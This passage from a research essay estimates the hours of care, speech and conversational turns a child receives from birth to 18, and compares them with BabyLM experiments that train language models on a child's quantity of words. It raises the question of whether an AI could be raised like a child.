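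The choice of hours to record also matters. Soderstrom and Wittebolle recorded 11 children aged 12 to 29 months in Winnipeg, some at home and some in daycare, and divided the days into 3,666 five-minute blocks. How much adults talked depended on the activity and the time of day, with the most speech during structured activities. Homes and daycares were similar overall. The researchers excluded another child because the mother had switched the recorder off at naptime, which inflated the rates. *Child activity contexts and language environments* (2024) also found that speech varied with activity, using daylong recordings of American infants aged 6 to 17 months. The infants heard more speech directed at them during social activities, and more speech directed at other people while they played alone.

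### How often caregivers reply, and how fast

A turn is a contingent reply only if the adult is responding to what the child did. Usually someone has to watch a film and judge whether the parent's words or actions fit the child's. Researchers often require the response to come within about three seconds, while LENA allows five.

*A Longitudinal Study of Preterm Infants at 12 and 30 Months* observed 20 parents playing with infants born early. Parents talked about the object an infant was handling 2.2 times a minute on average, with a range from 0.8 to 5.0. They touched or held the same object 1.6 times a minute, but in about two thirds of those cases the parent had picked it up first. Parents therefore followed the infant in handling an object roughly once every two minutes (1.55 − 1.08 = 0.47 times a minute).

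The spoken rate of 2.2 a minute is about 130 an hour, more than three times LENA's 38 turns an hour. The two figures measure different things, and the infants in one sample were preterm, but one would expect a higher rate when parents have a few minutes set aside for play.

Typical delays are short. The mothers whom Schatz and colleagues recorded at home responded within seconds. Perapoch Amadó and colleagues cite earlier work in which parents and infants coordinated shifts of attention within fractions of a second. These delays were measured when the caregiver was already engaged. A daylong average would also have to include the times when a child called out and nobody came, which researchers rarely measure.

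Crying is an exception, because an observer can note every cry and what happened next. *Sensitive responsiveness and multiple caregiving networks among Mbendjele BaYaka hunter-gatherers* (2023) reports on 12-hour observations of 18 children under five in the Republic of Congo. Someone, often not the mother, responded quickly to virtually every bout of crying, always with comfort and never with scolding. *Lonely, stressed-out moms* cites a similar result for the !Kung of southern Africa, where someone other than the mother answered nearly half of the recorded cries, either alone or with her.

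### Holding, minding and being nearby

Caregivers spend a lot of the day taking few or no conversational turns with a child. In the American Time Use Survey, government interviewers ask people to describe each activity from the previous day. Adults who live with a child under six report spending about two hours a day on childcare as their main activity, including feeding, washing, playing and reading. That falls to about 50 minutes when the youngest child is between 6 and 17. Adults with a child under 13 report roughly another five hours with a child in their care while they did something else.

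These figures measure the care each adult gives, but an interaction budget needs the care each child receives. If two parents each report two hours of active care, their child might get four hours, or only two if the parents always provide it together. A parent who reads to two children together reports the time once, although both children receive it. The survey's figures for parents also exclude care by nursery workers.

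*Infant placement and language exposure in daily life* (Malachowski, Salo and colleagues, 2023) measured one kind of care more directly: how often infants are held. The researchers texted 60 American mothers of 4- to 6-month-olds twelve times a day for three days to ask where their baby was. When a baby was awake, someone was holding it on 41% of the occasions. The rest of the time it was mostly on the floor, in a seat or in a cot. Recordings also picked up less speech from nearby adults when the baby was in a place meant for independent play or looking around, about 18 words a minute compared with 31 at other times.

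Young babies are awake for much less than 14 hours a day. In *Couple Relationship Quality and the Infant Home Language Environment*, recordings averaged 15.4 hours, and only 9.1 hours remained after the researchers removed naps. If the American babies were also awake for 9.1 hours a day, they spent 41% of that time, or about 3.7 hours, in someone's arms. This estimate may be high for the country as a whole, because the American mothers chose days when they expected to be with the baby, and 90% of them had a degree.

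Foraging societies show how much care children get where adults don't leave for an office. *Reframing Mother–Child Closeness and Cooperative Caregiving* (Tanaka, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the !Xun of Namibia with the Baka of Cameroon. An observer followed each of 40 children during the daytime for a total of 8 or 16 hours and recorded whether anyone held the child in each 30-second interval. Among !Xun children under two and a half, mothers held the child in 27% of intervals and other people in 15%. The Baka figures were 28% and 24%. These children were therefore held for at most 3.4 hours of an eight-hour observation day among the !Xun and 4.2 hours among the Baka. The true values are somewhat lower, because even a two-second hold counts as a full interval, and some intervals may be counted twice because both the mother and someone else held the child.

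Holding almost stops after that. Between the ages of two and a half and five, mothers and others together held !Xun children in about 2% of intervals and Baka children in about 9%. By then, !Xun children were in groups of children and adolescents without adults in 61% of intervals, and Baka children in 41%. Older children in such groups often look after the younger ones. This is still care under the broad definition of caregiver interaction, but most of it doesn't come from adults.

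The highest figure comes from the BaYaka, a hunter-gatherer people. Archaeology Magazine (2023) reports that Nikhil Chaudhary and his colleagues put attentive care and physical contact for infants at about nine hours a day. This figure includes more than holding, which probably explains much of why it is higher than those for the !Xun and Baka. Children often had more than ten caregivers and sometimes more than twenty. People other than the mother provided 40–50% of the care, and a few individuals provided most of that.

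Being near a child is a much weaker measure. Chaudhary, Page and colleagues (2024), in *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks*, had everyone in nine BaYaka and Agta camps wear a small radio device for five to nine days. (The Agta are foragers in the Philippines.) Every two minutes, each device recorded who was within three metres. Someone that close can watch a child and step in, but the devices could not show how often anyone did. The researchers also treated everyone over four as a possible caregiver, because children that young look after babies in these camps. Their data give each person's share of the time near a child, which can't be converted into hours of care.

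### School and adolescence

Schoolchildren spend much of the day with an adult who is also responsible for many other children. A school year of 180 days at six and a half hours a day comes to 1,170 hours, or about 14,000 hours between the ages of 6 and 18. If a teacher divided her attention equally among 25 pupils, each would get about 560 of those hours. But teachers mostly address the whole class at once. For each pupil, that speech is somewhere between directed and overheard, and the definitions researchers use for toddlers don't make clear how to count it.

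Time with parents declines during the same years. Reed Larson, Maryse Richards and colleagues (1996), in *Changes in Adolescents' Daily Interactions With Their Families From Ages 10 to 18*, gave pagers to 220 American schoolchildren and asked what they were doing at more than 16,000 random moments in total. The share of waking time spent with family fell from 35% to 14% between about ages 10 and 18. Assuming 14 waking hours a day at age 10 and 15 at age 18, that is a drop from 4.9 hours a day to 2.1. Time spent talking with parents stayed roughly constant, and most of the lost hours were ones in which the family had been together without saying much. The participants were all white and from working- or middle-class families, and the data predate the smartphone, so present figures may well be different.

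Daylong counts of conversational turns become scarce well before adolescence. *The Causal Effect of Parent–Child Interactions on Child Language Development* used 16-hour recordings at ages three and four, near the upper end of the age range for such recordings. There seem to be no comparable counts for ten- or fifteen-year-olds, and no measurements of how quickly parents answer them. A teenager's conversations may also last half an hour without a break, and a turn count developed for babbling infants is a poor measure of those.

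### A budget from birth to 18

No study has followed a child for 18 years with a recorder and an observer, so none of the totals below is measured. "Extrapolated" means that a rate measured at some ages or in some families is applied to the others. "Guessed" means that at least one important input isn't based on any measurement.

**Waking hours.** Fourteen waking hours a day for 18 years gives 91,980 hours (14 × 365 × 18). Infants are awake for less of the day than this and teenagers for more, but the errors nearly cancel. Using 11 hours a day up to age three, 12.5 up to six, 14 up to twelve and 15 after that gives about 89,000 hours. The low and high versions use 13 and 15 hours a day throughout.

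**Caregiver present.** The middle estimate assumes that someone is in charge of the child for every waking hour until six (about 25,700 hours). It uses Larson and colleagues' 35% for ages 6 to 12 (10,700 hours) and the average of 35% and 14% for the teens (8,000 hours), and adds 14,000 hours of school. The low estimate leaves out school and halves the hours between three and six, to allow for childhoods like those of the !Xun and Baka, in which no adult is around for much of the day. The high estimate assumes that an adult is within call for all waking hours until twelve, and for ten hours a day after that.

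**Active care.** The low version counts the time one American adult reports, two hours a day for six years and 50 minutes a day for the next twelve, for a total of 8,000 hours. The middle version doubles this by assuming two parents who never care for the child at the same time. The high version uses the BaYaka figure of nine hours a day for the first three years instead. Probably no child has experienced this combination.

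**Hours spoken to.** Based on random clips, young children are spoken to for an average of 44 minutes a day. At that rate, a child would be spoken to for 4,800 hours over 18 years. Nobody knows how the rate changes after early childhood, so the low version halves it from age six and the high version doubles it. At the lowest rate estimated for the Tsimane', the 18-year total would be about 660 hours.

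The high version uses LENA's count of 450 turns a day without adjustment and applies it to all 18 years. The middle version assumes that half of those turns are real exchanges, and the low version assumes a quarter. As a rough check, the middle figures imply one turn for every 11 or 12 seconds of speech to the child, which is plausible for a caregiver who often says several things before the child responds.

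| Birth to 18 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking hours | 85,000 (guessed) | 92,000 (extrapolated) | 99,000 (guessed) |
| Hours with a caregiver present | 38,000 (extrapolated) | 59,000 (extrapolated) | 78,000 (guessed) |
| Hours of active care | 8,000 (extrapolated) | 16,000 (extrapolated) | 21,500 (guessed) |
| Hours spoken to | 3,200 (guessed) | 4,800 (extrapolated) | 8,000 (guessed) |
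| Conversational turns | 0.7 million (guessed) | 1.5 million (guessed) | 3.0 million (extrapolated) |

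## Deciding which parts of the interaction a learner needs

A developer would want to supply the least interaction that works, so it would have to find out which parts of the interaction children learn from. Recordings would be enough if children learn mainly from hearing words, but if they learn mainly from people who notice what they are doing and answer promptly, someone would have to provide a large share of the 16,000 hours of active care.

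There is a fair amount of evidence about which parts of the interaction help children learn language. Responsive talk directed at them helps, but they also seem to learn something from speech addressed to other people. There is much less evidence about which parts make a child kind or honest, which a developer raising an AI for safety would most want to know.

### How well the amount of talk predicts language

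*How strong is the relationship between caregiver speech and language development?* (Coffey and Snedeker, 2025) pooled 71 studies with 4,760 participants. In each study, researchers recorded a caregiver talking to a child, measured a feature of the talk, such as the number of words, and compared it with the child's language. The pooled correlation was 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.29. At that correlation, differences in caregiver speech account for about 6% of the variation in children's language (0.24² ≈ 0.06). If a parent talks more than 84% of other parents do, the child's language would be expected to be ahead of about 59% of other children's, compared with 50% if the parent talked an average amount.

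The correlation was similar whatever the researchers counted. It was 0.19 for the number of utterances, 0.21 for their average length, 0.23 for the number of words and 0.27 for the number of different words, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Parents who say more also tend to use more different words (the median correlation between the two was 0.88), so a developer can't tell from these studies whether to pay for more talk or for more varied talk.

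These correlations are much weaker than the one Hart and Risley reported. In their 42 families, the variety of the parents' words accounted for 53% of the variation in children's vocabulary, compared with 7% in the pooled studies. Coffey and Snedeker call the older result an outlier, even allowing for its small sample. They suggest it may be partly due to Hart and Risley choosing families from the extremes of the social scale, because those families differed in many ways besides how much they talked.

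The pooled figure could be too low, because most of the recordings were short, with a median length between 12 and 27 minutes, depending on the measure. Short recordings give a noisy measurement of talk, which weakens any correlation with it. But studies with longer recordings did not find stronger correlations for the number of words. The figure could also be too high. Small studies of word variety reported suspiciously large correlations, as would happen if some researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

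Coffey and Snedeker also checked for diminishing returns, which matter when looking for a minimum. If extra talk stopped helping beyond some point, the correlation should be weaker in samples where children heard more, but they found no sign of this. However, the median study of word counts recorded 46 words a minute, or 2,760 an hour, whereas the random clips from daylong recordings imply roughly 370 to 550 directed words an hour. All the families also lived in urban societies. The check therefore provides little evidence about what happens at low rates of talk, where the minimum would be.

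### Genes as well as talk

Most of these studies recorded children with their biological parents, so a talkative mother may have a talkative son because he inherited whatever makes her talkative. Children also affect how much people say to them, since a toddler who answers is more enjoyable to talk to than one who doesn't. Either effect would produce a correlation between the amount of talk children hear and their language development, even if the talk taught them nothing.

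Dale, Tosto and colleagues (2015), in *Why does parental language input style predict child language development?*, used twins to estimate how much this matters. Parents of 8,395 pairs of twins in England and Wales filled in questionnaires about each twin's language and about how often they did things with that twin like looking at books or talking during chores. Identical twins have the same genes, whereas fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, the children's genes are probably influencing how their parents treat them.

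At age three, the talk that twins received correlated at 0.85 within identical pairs and 0.70 within fraternal pairs. Doubling the difference gives a rough estimate that the children's genes accounted for about 30% of the variation in this measure, even though it looks purely environmental.

To apply the same method to the link between talk and language, researchers check how well the talk addressed to one twin predicts the *other* twin's language, and whether it predicts better when the twins are identical. The correlation between talk and language was 0.22 to 0.27, about the same as in the meta-analysis. Genes accounted for 20% to 73% of that link, depending on the ages and tests compared, with a median of 40%.

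If genes also explained 40% of the pooled correlation of 0.24, about 0.14 would be left, or 2% of the variation between children. If they explained 73%, only 0.06 would be left. This calculation is rough, because the twin data began at age three and relied on parents' reports of their own behaviour. The genetic share may also be too low, because if a mother's genes make her talkative with both twins, whether identical or fraternal, this method tends to count the effect as shared environment.

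A developer should only care about the part of the correlation that genes don't explain, because an artificial learner inherits nothing from the people who talk to it. Some evidence suggests this part is real. Coffey and Snedeker point to a handful of studies of adopted children, most of which still found a correlation, and to trials in which researchers got parents to talk more. In one trial, Naja Ferjan Ramírez, Sarah Roseberry Lytle and Patricia Kuhl (2020) randomly assigned 71 families to receive coaching or not when their infants were 6, 10 and 14 months old. Coached parents took more conversational turns with their infants, who had vocabularies of about 100 words at 18 months, compared with about 60 for the others. But the parents reported the vocabularies themselves, and coaching may have made them better at noticing words.

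The twin questionnaire also covered how often parents corrected a child's pronunciation, grammar or choice of words. Children who were corrected more had slightly worse language (correlations of −0.06 to −0.13), probably because children who make more mistakes get corrected more. There is no sign here that correction speeds up language, although people who propose raising an AI like a child usually give it a large role. Correcting a child's behavior, such as hitting his sister, could have quite different effects.

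### Turns, and who produces them

Several researchers think that conversational turns matter more than words. In a meta-analysis of 17 studies that used LENA recorders, counts of adult words accounted for 4% of the variation in children's language, and counts of turns accounted for 9% (Wang and colleagues, 2020, cited in Coffey and Snedeker).

Turns may predict language well partly because they reflect how talkative the child is. A chatty child will have more turns than a quiet one with the same parent, and the number of times the child vocalised also accounted for 9%. This makes it less clear that a developer should prioritise turns.

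Following the same children over time helps a little in working out whether conversational turns build vocabulary. For *The Longitudinal Relationship Between Conversational Turn-Taking and Vocabulary Growth in Early Language Development* (2021), Seamus Donnelly and Evan Kidd made daylong recordings of 122 Australian children every three months from 9 to 24 months of age. Children who had more turns went on to gain vocabulary faster, even after allowing for how many adult words they heard. Children whose vocabularies grew faster also went on to have more turns. This pattern would be expected if turns and vocabulary growth each help the other, though a stable trait of the child could produce some of it.

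The most striking long-term result comes from Jill Gilkerson and colleagues (2018), several of whom worked for the foundation that develops LENA. They tested children about ten years after recording them. Turn counts at 18 to 24 months accounted for 14% to 27% of the variation in IQ and verbal skills, after adjusting for social class. These figures are surprisingly high, because the correlations are usually weak even when researchers measure talk and language at about the same time. The study did not remove the genetic part of the correlation either, and bright, talkative toddlers tend to stay that way into their teens.

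### Live speakers and well-timed replies

Experiments avoid the problem of genes, because the researcher decides which children get which experience. In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (2003), Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu gave American nine-month-olds 12 laboratory sessions of 25 minutes each. Native Mandarin speakers read to and played with some of the infants, while a control group had the same kind of sessions in English. Afterwards, the Mandarin group could distinguish two Mandarin speech sounds that English doesn't, about as well as infants growing up in Taiwan. Other infants who got the same speakers and materials from a DVD or a sound recording showed no measurable learning.

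The sessions totaled five hours, about as much directed speech as a child in the random clips hears in a week (300 minutes ÷ 44 minutes a day ≈ 7 days). So this narrow skill required very little exposure, as long as a person was there.

The same thing happens with words. In *Do Babies Learn From Baby Media?*, Judy DeLoache and colleagues (2010) had children aged 12 to 18 months watch a popular vocabulary DVD at home several times a week for a month. They learned no more of its words than children who never saw it. The children who learned the most had no DVD, but their parents had agreed to try to teach them the words during the day.

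A live speaker, unlike a recording, is physically present and can respond. *Skype Me!* (2014), by Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff, separates the effects of these two differences. An experimenter taught new verbs to 36 children aged 24 to 30 months, either in person, over video chat, or through a recording of her video chat with a different child. In the recording she smiled, asked questions and paused for answers, but at the wrong moments for the child watching. Children learned the verbs in person and over video chat, but not from the recording. By the age of two, timely replies seem to matter more than having the speaker in the room.

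Michael Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade tested timing more directly in *Social Feedback to Infants' Babbling Facilitates Rapid Phonological Learning* (2008). They told the mothers of 60 infants, aged about nine and a half months, when to speak. Half of the mothers spoke just after their own infant babbled. The others spoke equally often, but on a schedule taken from another infant's session. The infants who got prompt replies soon changed their babbling to follow the sound patterns of their mothers' speech, but the infants who got mistimed replies did not. Both groups heard a similar amount of speech, so the timing must have made the difference.

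What the adult talks about may also matter. Michael Tomasello and Michael Farrar (1986) taught new words to ten 17-month-olds, sometimes by naming whatever the child was already looking at and sometimes by drawing the child's attention to something else. The children learned better when the adult followed their attention. *The function and evolution of child-directed communication* (Schick, Fryns and colleagues, 2022) treats joint attention, in which adult and child attend to the same thing, as the main thing that makes directed talk useful, because it narrows down what a new word could mean.

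None of these experiments shows that a learner needs prompt replies all day. The samples were small, and the learners were taught only a speech sound, a few verbs or a babbling pattern, usually within an hour or so. The experiments also don't establish why replies help. Schick and colleagues describe a similar effect in marmosets, small monkeys whose infants develop adult calls sooner if adults answer more of their calls. The answers might lead the infants to practise more, or might make them less stressed. If the main benefit is practice, a developer could provide that more cheaply than prompt replies.

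### Children who overhear

In some communities, though, adults rarely address infants, and the children still learn to talk. In *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, Ruthe Foushee and Mahesh Srinivasan tested 21 Tseltal infants aged 5 to 15 months for early signs of this learning. None of the infants could walk yet, and they spent most of the day in slings on their mothers' backs, where they could hear and partly see everything their mothers did.

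Each infant sat on the mother's lap in front of two screens showing, for example, a baby and some corn. The mother kept her eyes closed and repeated a sentence she heard through headphones, while a camera filmed where the infant looked. An infant who looks at the corn more when the mother says "corn" than when she says "baby" probably knows at least one of the words. On average, the share of time infants spent looking at a picture was 11 percentage points higher when the mother named it than when she named the other. Seventeen of the 21 infants showed a difference in this direction. American infants of similar ages have had broadly similar scores on this kind of test.

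The infants' knowledge of these nouns doesn't by itself show that they learned by overhearing, because they may have heard enough directed speech to learn the nouns that way. In the random clips, Tseltal children under three heard about as much directed speech as North American ones. At that rate, an 11-month-old would have heard about 240 hours of it, or between 1.4 and 2.1 million words, which is plenty for learning the word for "baby". Ethnographers report that Tseltal adults talk less to children who can't yet walk, so the true figure for these infants could be much lower, which would make overhearing a more likely explanation.

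Foushee and Srinivasan therefore also tested greetings. Tseltal adults greet one another with a title that depends on the other person's sex and age, and nobody greets an infant this way. They showed infants pairs of faces, such as an old woman and a young man, while the mother said one of the titles. Eleven of the 15 infants with enough usable trials tended to look at the matching face. With so few infants, the average preference for that face was not statistically significant (p-values ranged from 0.06 to about 0.12).

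A second analysis used more of the trials and gave a clear positive result, but it modelled looking in 20-millisecond slices. Neighbouring slices usually belong to the same glance, so they aren't separate evidence, and the result probably looks more certain than it should. The greetings are also an easy case, since people say them loudly, often and with a distinctive intonation. The infants had probably learned something by overhearing, but it's harder to say how far that extends to ordinary conversation.

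In laboratory experiments, children as young as two can learn a new word by watching one adult teach it to another. Foushee and Srinivasan note that these experiments make learning easy, because the speaker usually repeats a single word many times and points at the object, with nothing else competing for the child's attention. No study they know of has found that children who overhear more speech at home gain vocabulary faster. The three studies of overheard speech in Coffey and Snedeker's sample found no relationship either.

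Schick and colleagues reconcile the two sets of findings by suggesting that children become competent speakers either way, and that a lot of directed speech mostly adds vocabulary and a wider range of constructions. They leave open whether overheard speech would eventually add these too, but more slowly. If they are right, the minimum for learning a language could be very low. Tsimane' children learn to talk while hearing, by the lowest estimate, about 110 hours of directed speech in three years, plus whatever they overhear. A developer who wanted a learner with an unusually large vocabulary would need more language than that, but probably wouldn't get it from caregivers.

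### Watching people instead of talking to them

Byrnes suspects that most social learning comes from watching. Interaction may be the smaller part, though he doesn't think a developer could leave it out entirely. He relies on David Lancy's *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which reviews how children pick up skills and customs in many societies. Lancy concludes that adults rarely teach children directly. When they do, it is mostly to manage the child's behavior at the time, and children learn the important skills without lessons. Byrnes thinks educated Westerners overrate instruction because their own culture has so much of it.

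Watching, in his sense, takes effort. A girl watching her aunt weave decides what to look at, guesses what her aunt will do next, and later tries it herself with string. If most social learning works like this, a developer could replace many hours of conversation with recordings of people, and perhaps speed them up.

The DVD experiments seem to count against this, since infants watched people speaking Mandarin and learned nothing. But those speakers were addressing an infant they couldn't see or answer, whereas a child in a village watches people respond to each other. Katherine O'Doherty and colleagues (2011) tested this difference in *Third-Party Social Interaction and Word Learning From Video*. A speaker, either in the room or on video, named objects to the toddler or to another adult. Across two studies with 96 toddlers aged about two and a half, the children learned best when they took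 part in a two-way exchange or watched one, even on video. This supports Byrnes's view, at least for children old enough to follow a conversation between other people.

Infants may also learn poorly from screens because they don't pay attention to them. A machine might not have this problem, since a developer can make it process every frame of a video. Goldstein and Schwade's result is harder for developers to address. The infants in that experiment learned from what happened just after they made sounds themselves, and recordings of other people don't show how anyone would react to the learner's own attempts.

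Lancy's evidence also shows only that children can do without much *teaching*, which is a narrower claim than Byrnes needs. The girl watching her aunt has spent years among people who fed her, answered her when she cried and told her off when she grabbed things. Lancy's work doesn't show how she would have turned out if she had only watched these people and never interacted with them. I expect that watching alone would work well for learning skills and customs, and less well for learning how to treat someone who is reacting to you, but nobody has run the experiment.

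### Conduct and character

Nearly all of this research measures vocabulary and grammar, but a child can speak well and still bully his classmates. Even if five hours with a Mandarin speaker are enough to learn a speech sound, we can't infer from that how many hours it takes to learn not to lie.

Few studies have measured early interaction in the home and then measured the children's behaviour years later. *Predicting developmental outcomes in middle childhood from early life language and parenting* (von Stumm, O'Reilly and d'Apice, 2022) did so with 107 British families. The children wore recorders for three full days when they were between two and four. Software counted the words adults spoke near them, and research assistants listened to half an hour from each family and rated how warm or critical the parents were. Four years later, the parents of 89 of the children filled in questionnaires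 about language, school, behavioural difficulties and prosocial behaviour such as sharing.

Neither the amount of talk nor the parenting ratings significantly predicted any of these outcomes. The correlation between the number of adult words and later prosocial behaviour was 0.06. Warmer parenting was associated with slightly more behavioural difficulties later (a correlation of 0.23), perhaps because parents make more effort with a difficult child.

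I wouldn't read much into this. With 89 children, a measured correlation of 0.06 is compatible with a true value from about −0.15 to 0.26, so the study could have missed an effect as large as the one Coffey and Snedeker found for language. The word counts included overheard speech. Most of the parents had degrees, and hardly any were harsh while the recorder was running (the average rating for critical parenting was 1.01 on a scale that starts at 1), so the study can't show whether harshness matters.

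Larger studies have found links between the kind of parenting children receive and their later conduct. von Stumm and colleagues cite Boeldt and colleagues, who followed 547 children and found fewer behaviour problems between the ages of 7 and 12 among those whose parents had been warm and encouraging early on. They also cite Akcinar and Baydar, who followed 1,009 mothers and children and linked physically harsh parenting to more aggression and disobedience. These links tend to be weaker than the ones between talk and language, and the problem of shared genes applies to them too. A developer also can't use them to work out how many hours of interaction a learner needs.

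Melissa Milkie, Kei Nomaguchi and Kathleen Denny (2015) did look at hours in *Does the Amount of Time Mothers Spend With Children or Adolescents Matter?*, using time diaries from an American survey. Among 1,605 children aged 3 to 11, the time mothers spent with them was unrelated to their behaviour, emotions or school results. Among 778 adolescents, those who spent more time doing things with their mothers were less delinquent. But the diaries covered only a couple of days per child, so they are a noisy measure of a childhood, and teenagers who are getting into trouble probably avoid their mothers. The result for younger children fits Byrnes's view that ordinary differences between parents have little lasting effect, though the noise could also have hidden a modest effect.

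Severe neglect clearly harms children. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox, Charles Zeanah and colleagues randomly assigned 136 young children from Romanian orphanages to foster families or to the usual care. Most of the children in usual care stayed in an institution at first. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues (2015) reported that, at age 12, the children assigned to foster families had fewer problems such as aggression and rule-breaking. Because the assignment was random, genes can't explain the difference.

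But moving to a family changed almost everything at once. The children got fewer and more permanent caregivers, more conversation, more affection and a normal home, and the trial can't separate their effects. It shows that the orphanages provided too little of something that matters for conduct, but not which part was missing or how far a developer could cut an ordinary family's 16,000 hours before the same problems appeared.

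## What language models learn from a child's quantity of words

A child's worth of interaction would not be enough if a machine learned much less from it than a child does. Researchers can test this for words alone by training language models on about as many words as a child hears. The best of these models come close to adults on a standard grammar test. But they learn little about how the world works, and they fall well short of children in pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means.

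### A hundred thousand times as many words

*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of words a child hears by age 13 at less than 100 million. The figure for a typical American child may be well below that, since LENA's count of 12,000 adult words a day comes to 57 million over 13 years (12,000 × 365 × 13). Children on Rossel Island would pass 100 million words between the ages of four and seven if they kept overhearing speech at the rate estimated for their first three years.

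Developers pretrain language models on far more text than this. *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025) reports that current pretraining corpora exceed 10 trillion words, or 100,000 times the 13-year-old's total. A person talking without a break at 150 words a minute would need about 127,000 years to say that much. The website of the BabyLM research project gives an older example, DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla, which saw 1.4 trillion words in training, more than 10,000 for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

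These ratios exaggerate how much more text a model needs to learn what a child learns. A current model also learns to write software and translate between dozens of languages, which no 13-year-old can do. It would be fairer to train a model on as many words as a child encounters and test it on things children know.

### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition, started in 2023, to train the best language model on a limited number of words. Entrants to the main track may use up to 100 million words, roughly the number a child has heard by age 13. A smaller track allows 10 million, fewer than the 18 to 27 million words of directed and overheard speech estimated from the random clips for a child's first three years.

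The organisers provide a corpus, though entrants may replace it with their own. The 100-million-word version for 2024 and 2025 had this composition:

| Source | Million words |
|---|---|
| CHILDES, an archive of transcribed talk with children | 29 |
| Children's stories from Project Gutenberg | 26 |
| Film and television subtitles | 20 |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 15 |
| Conversations from the British National Corpus | 8 |
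| Switchboard, a collection of American telephone calls | 1 |

Mueller and colleagues explain that the CHILDES part, labeled "child-directed speech", also includes what the children said, so fewer than 29 million of its words were addressed to a child. A child who hears 44 minutes of directed speech a day gets between 1.6 and 2.4 million words a year and would need 12 to 18 years to hear 29 million. The transcripts come from many families, so no model trains on a years-long conversation with one child. About 40% of the corpus is writing, which a toddler encounters only if someone reads it aloud.

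Some entries used training text even less like a child's language input. The 2024 winner trained on equal parts of the BabyLM corpus, educational web pages and a synthetic collection. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) calculate that only about 10% of the winner's training text was child-directed speech.

In the first two rounds, entrants could also train their models on the same text as often as they liked. In 2024, the entries that used more computation tended to score higher, so the organisers capped repeated exposure from 2025 onwards. The current limits, set out in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), are 100 million words of exposure for a 10-million-word corpus and 1 billion for a 100-million-word corpus. A thousand-word story used ten times in training counts as 1,000 words of the corpus and 10,000 words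 of exposure.

Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, give two reasons for the cap: hundreds of repetitions of every sentence seemed implausible for a child, and allowing them favoured research groups with more computers. Bazin and colleagues point out that even ten passes are generous, because a child hears most sentences once. But children also remember some conversations and may learn from them again later, and nobody knows how many passes that is equivalent to.

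### What the tests ask

Most of the tests give a model two sentences, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike", and check which one it rates as more probable. The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 such pairs. A model that guesses would score 50%. An individual adult agrees with the expected answer about 89% of the time, and a majority vote of adults reaches 96%.

The world-knowledge test, EWoK, works in much the same way, but both answers are grammatical, and the wrong one conflicts with facts about the world. An item in this style might place a piano in front of Ali, have him turn left, and then compare "The piano is to Ali's right" with "The piano is to Ali's left".

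A third group of tests measures how human-like a model is, which can mean making the same mistakes as people or having difficulty in the same places. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses invented verbs. The past tense of "veed", for example, might be "ved", "veeded" or "vode". People differ in which they choose, and a model scores well if the probabilities it gives these forms follow the same pattern. Other tests check whether words that are hard for the model to predict also take people longer to read, and whether the model learns words in roughly the order that children do.

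### Good grammar, little knowledge

Small models learn a lot of grammar from as many words as a child hears. The table gives BLiMP scores for five systems. The GPT-BERT row comes from Mueller and colleagues, and the rest come from Bazin and colleagues.

| Model | 1 million words | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTa | 59% | 73% | 80% |
| GPT-2 | – | 66% | 75% |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | – | 80% | 85% |
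| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | – | 81.2% | 86.1% |
| Simple Diffusion, a 2025 winner | – | – | 77% |

GPT-BERT scores within three percentage points of an individual adult on this test. It learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in hidden words. Bazin and colleagues note that much of models' improvement on the test comes from the first 10 million words, and that the next 90 million add only five to nine points.

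The average also hides some serious failures. An English speaker turns "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike" into a question by moving the second auxiliary verb to the front, which gives "Does Mary who doesn't like her car like her bike?" A learner who followed the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary would produce "Doesn't Mary who like her car does like her bike?" Children master such questions early, although they rarely hear sentences that would rule out the simpler rule. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network on about 10 million words of CHILDES, and the networks favoured the correct rule in only 26% and 15% of cases.

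More text of the same kind may not fix this. In an experiment by Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2026), which Bazin and colleagues review, GPT-2 models did barely better than chance at forming questions, whether they were trained on 10 million words or 50 million.

World knowledge is a more general weakness. In 2024 most entries scored close to 50% on EWoK, and even GPT-BERT got only 58.4%. Some entrants had first reported 60–70%, but Mueller and colleagues traced much of that to a flaw in the scoring software, which always picked the same answer when a model rated both options equally. They suggest that the corpus may not contain the knowledge EWoK tests, or that these networks learn patterns of language more easily than facts about objects. The first explanation is quite plausible. People seldom tell a child that an object in front of her will be on her right after she turns left, because she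 can turn and see.

The 2025 round made little progress on the main track. In Charpentier and colleagues' results table, the best new entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained under the new exposure cap, averaged 63.0. On the 10-million-word track, a new entry beat GPT-BERT by 58.3 to 57.3. A few 2025 models came close on BLiMP to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, several hundred times their size. On tests of comprehension and inference, they scored below both Llama and people.

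Researchers have studied pragmatics less. Raha Askari and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models could tell when someone breaks an ordinary rule of conversation, such as being relevant or saying as much as the listener needs. If a girl asks where her shoes are and her brother replies "somewhere on Earth", his answer is grammatical and true but doesn't help her find them. Models did better with more training text, but those trained on 100 million words still did much worse than children. For a proposal to raise an AI to treat people well, this is more worrying than a few missed points on grammar, because a learner has to understand what people want from it before it can care about that.

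### A learner that cannot take instruction

Charpentier and colleagues also tried to test the models by putting the task in the prompt, as people do with commercial chatbots, but models with so little training couldn't reliably follow such prompts. The organisers instead had to train each model further on thousands of labelled examples per task.

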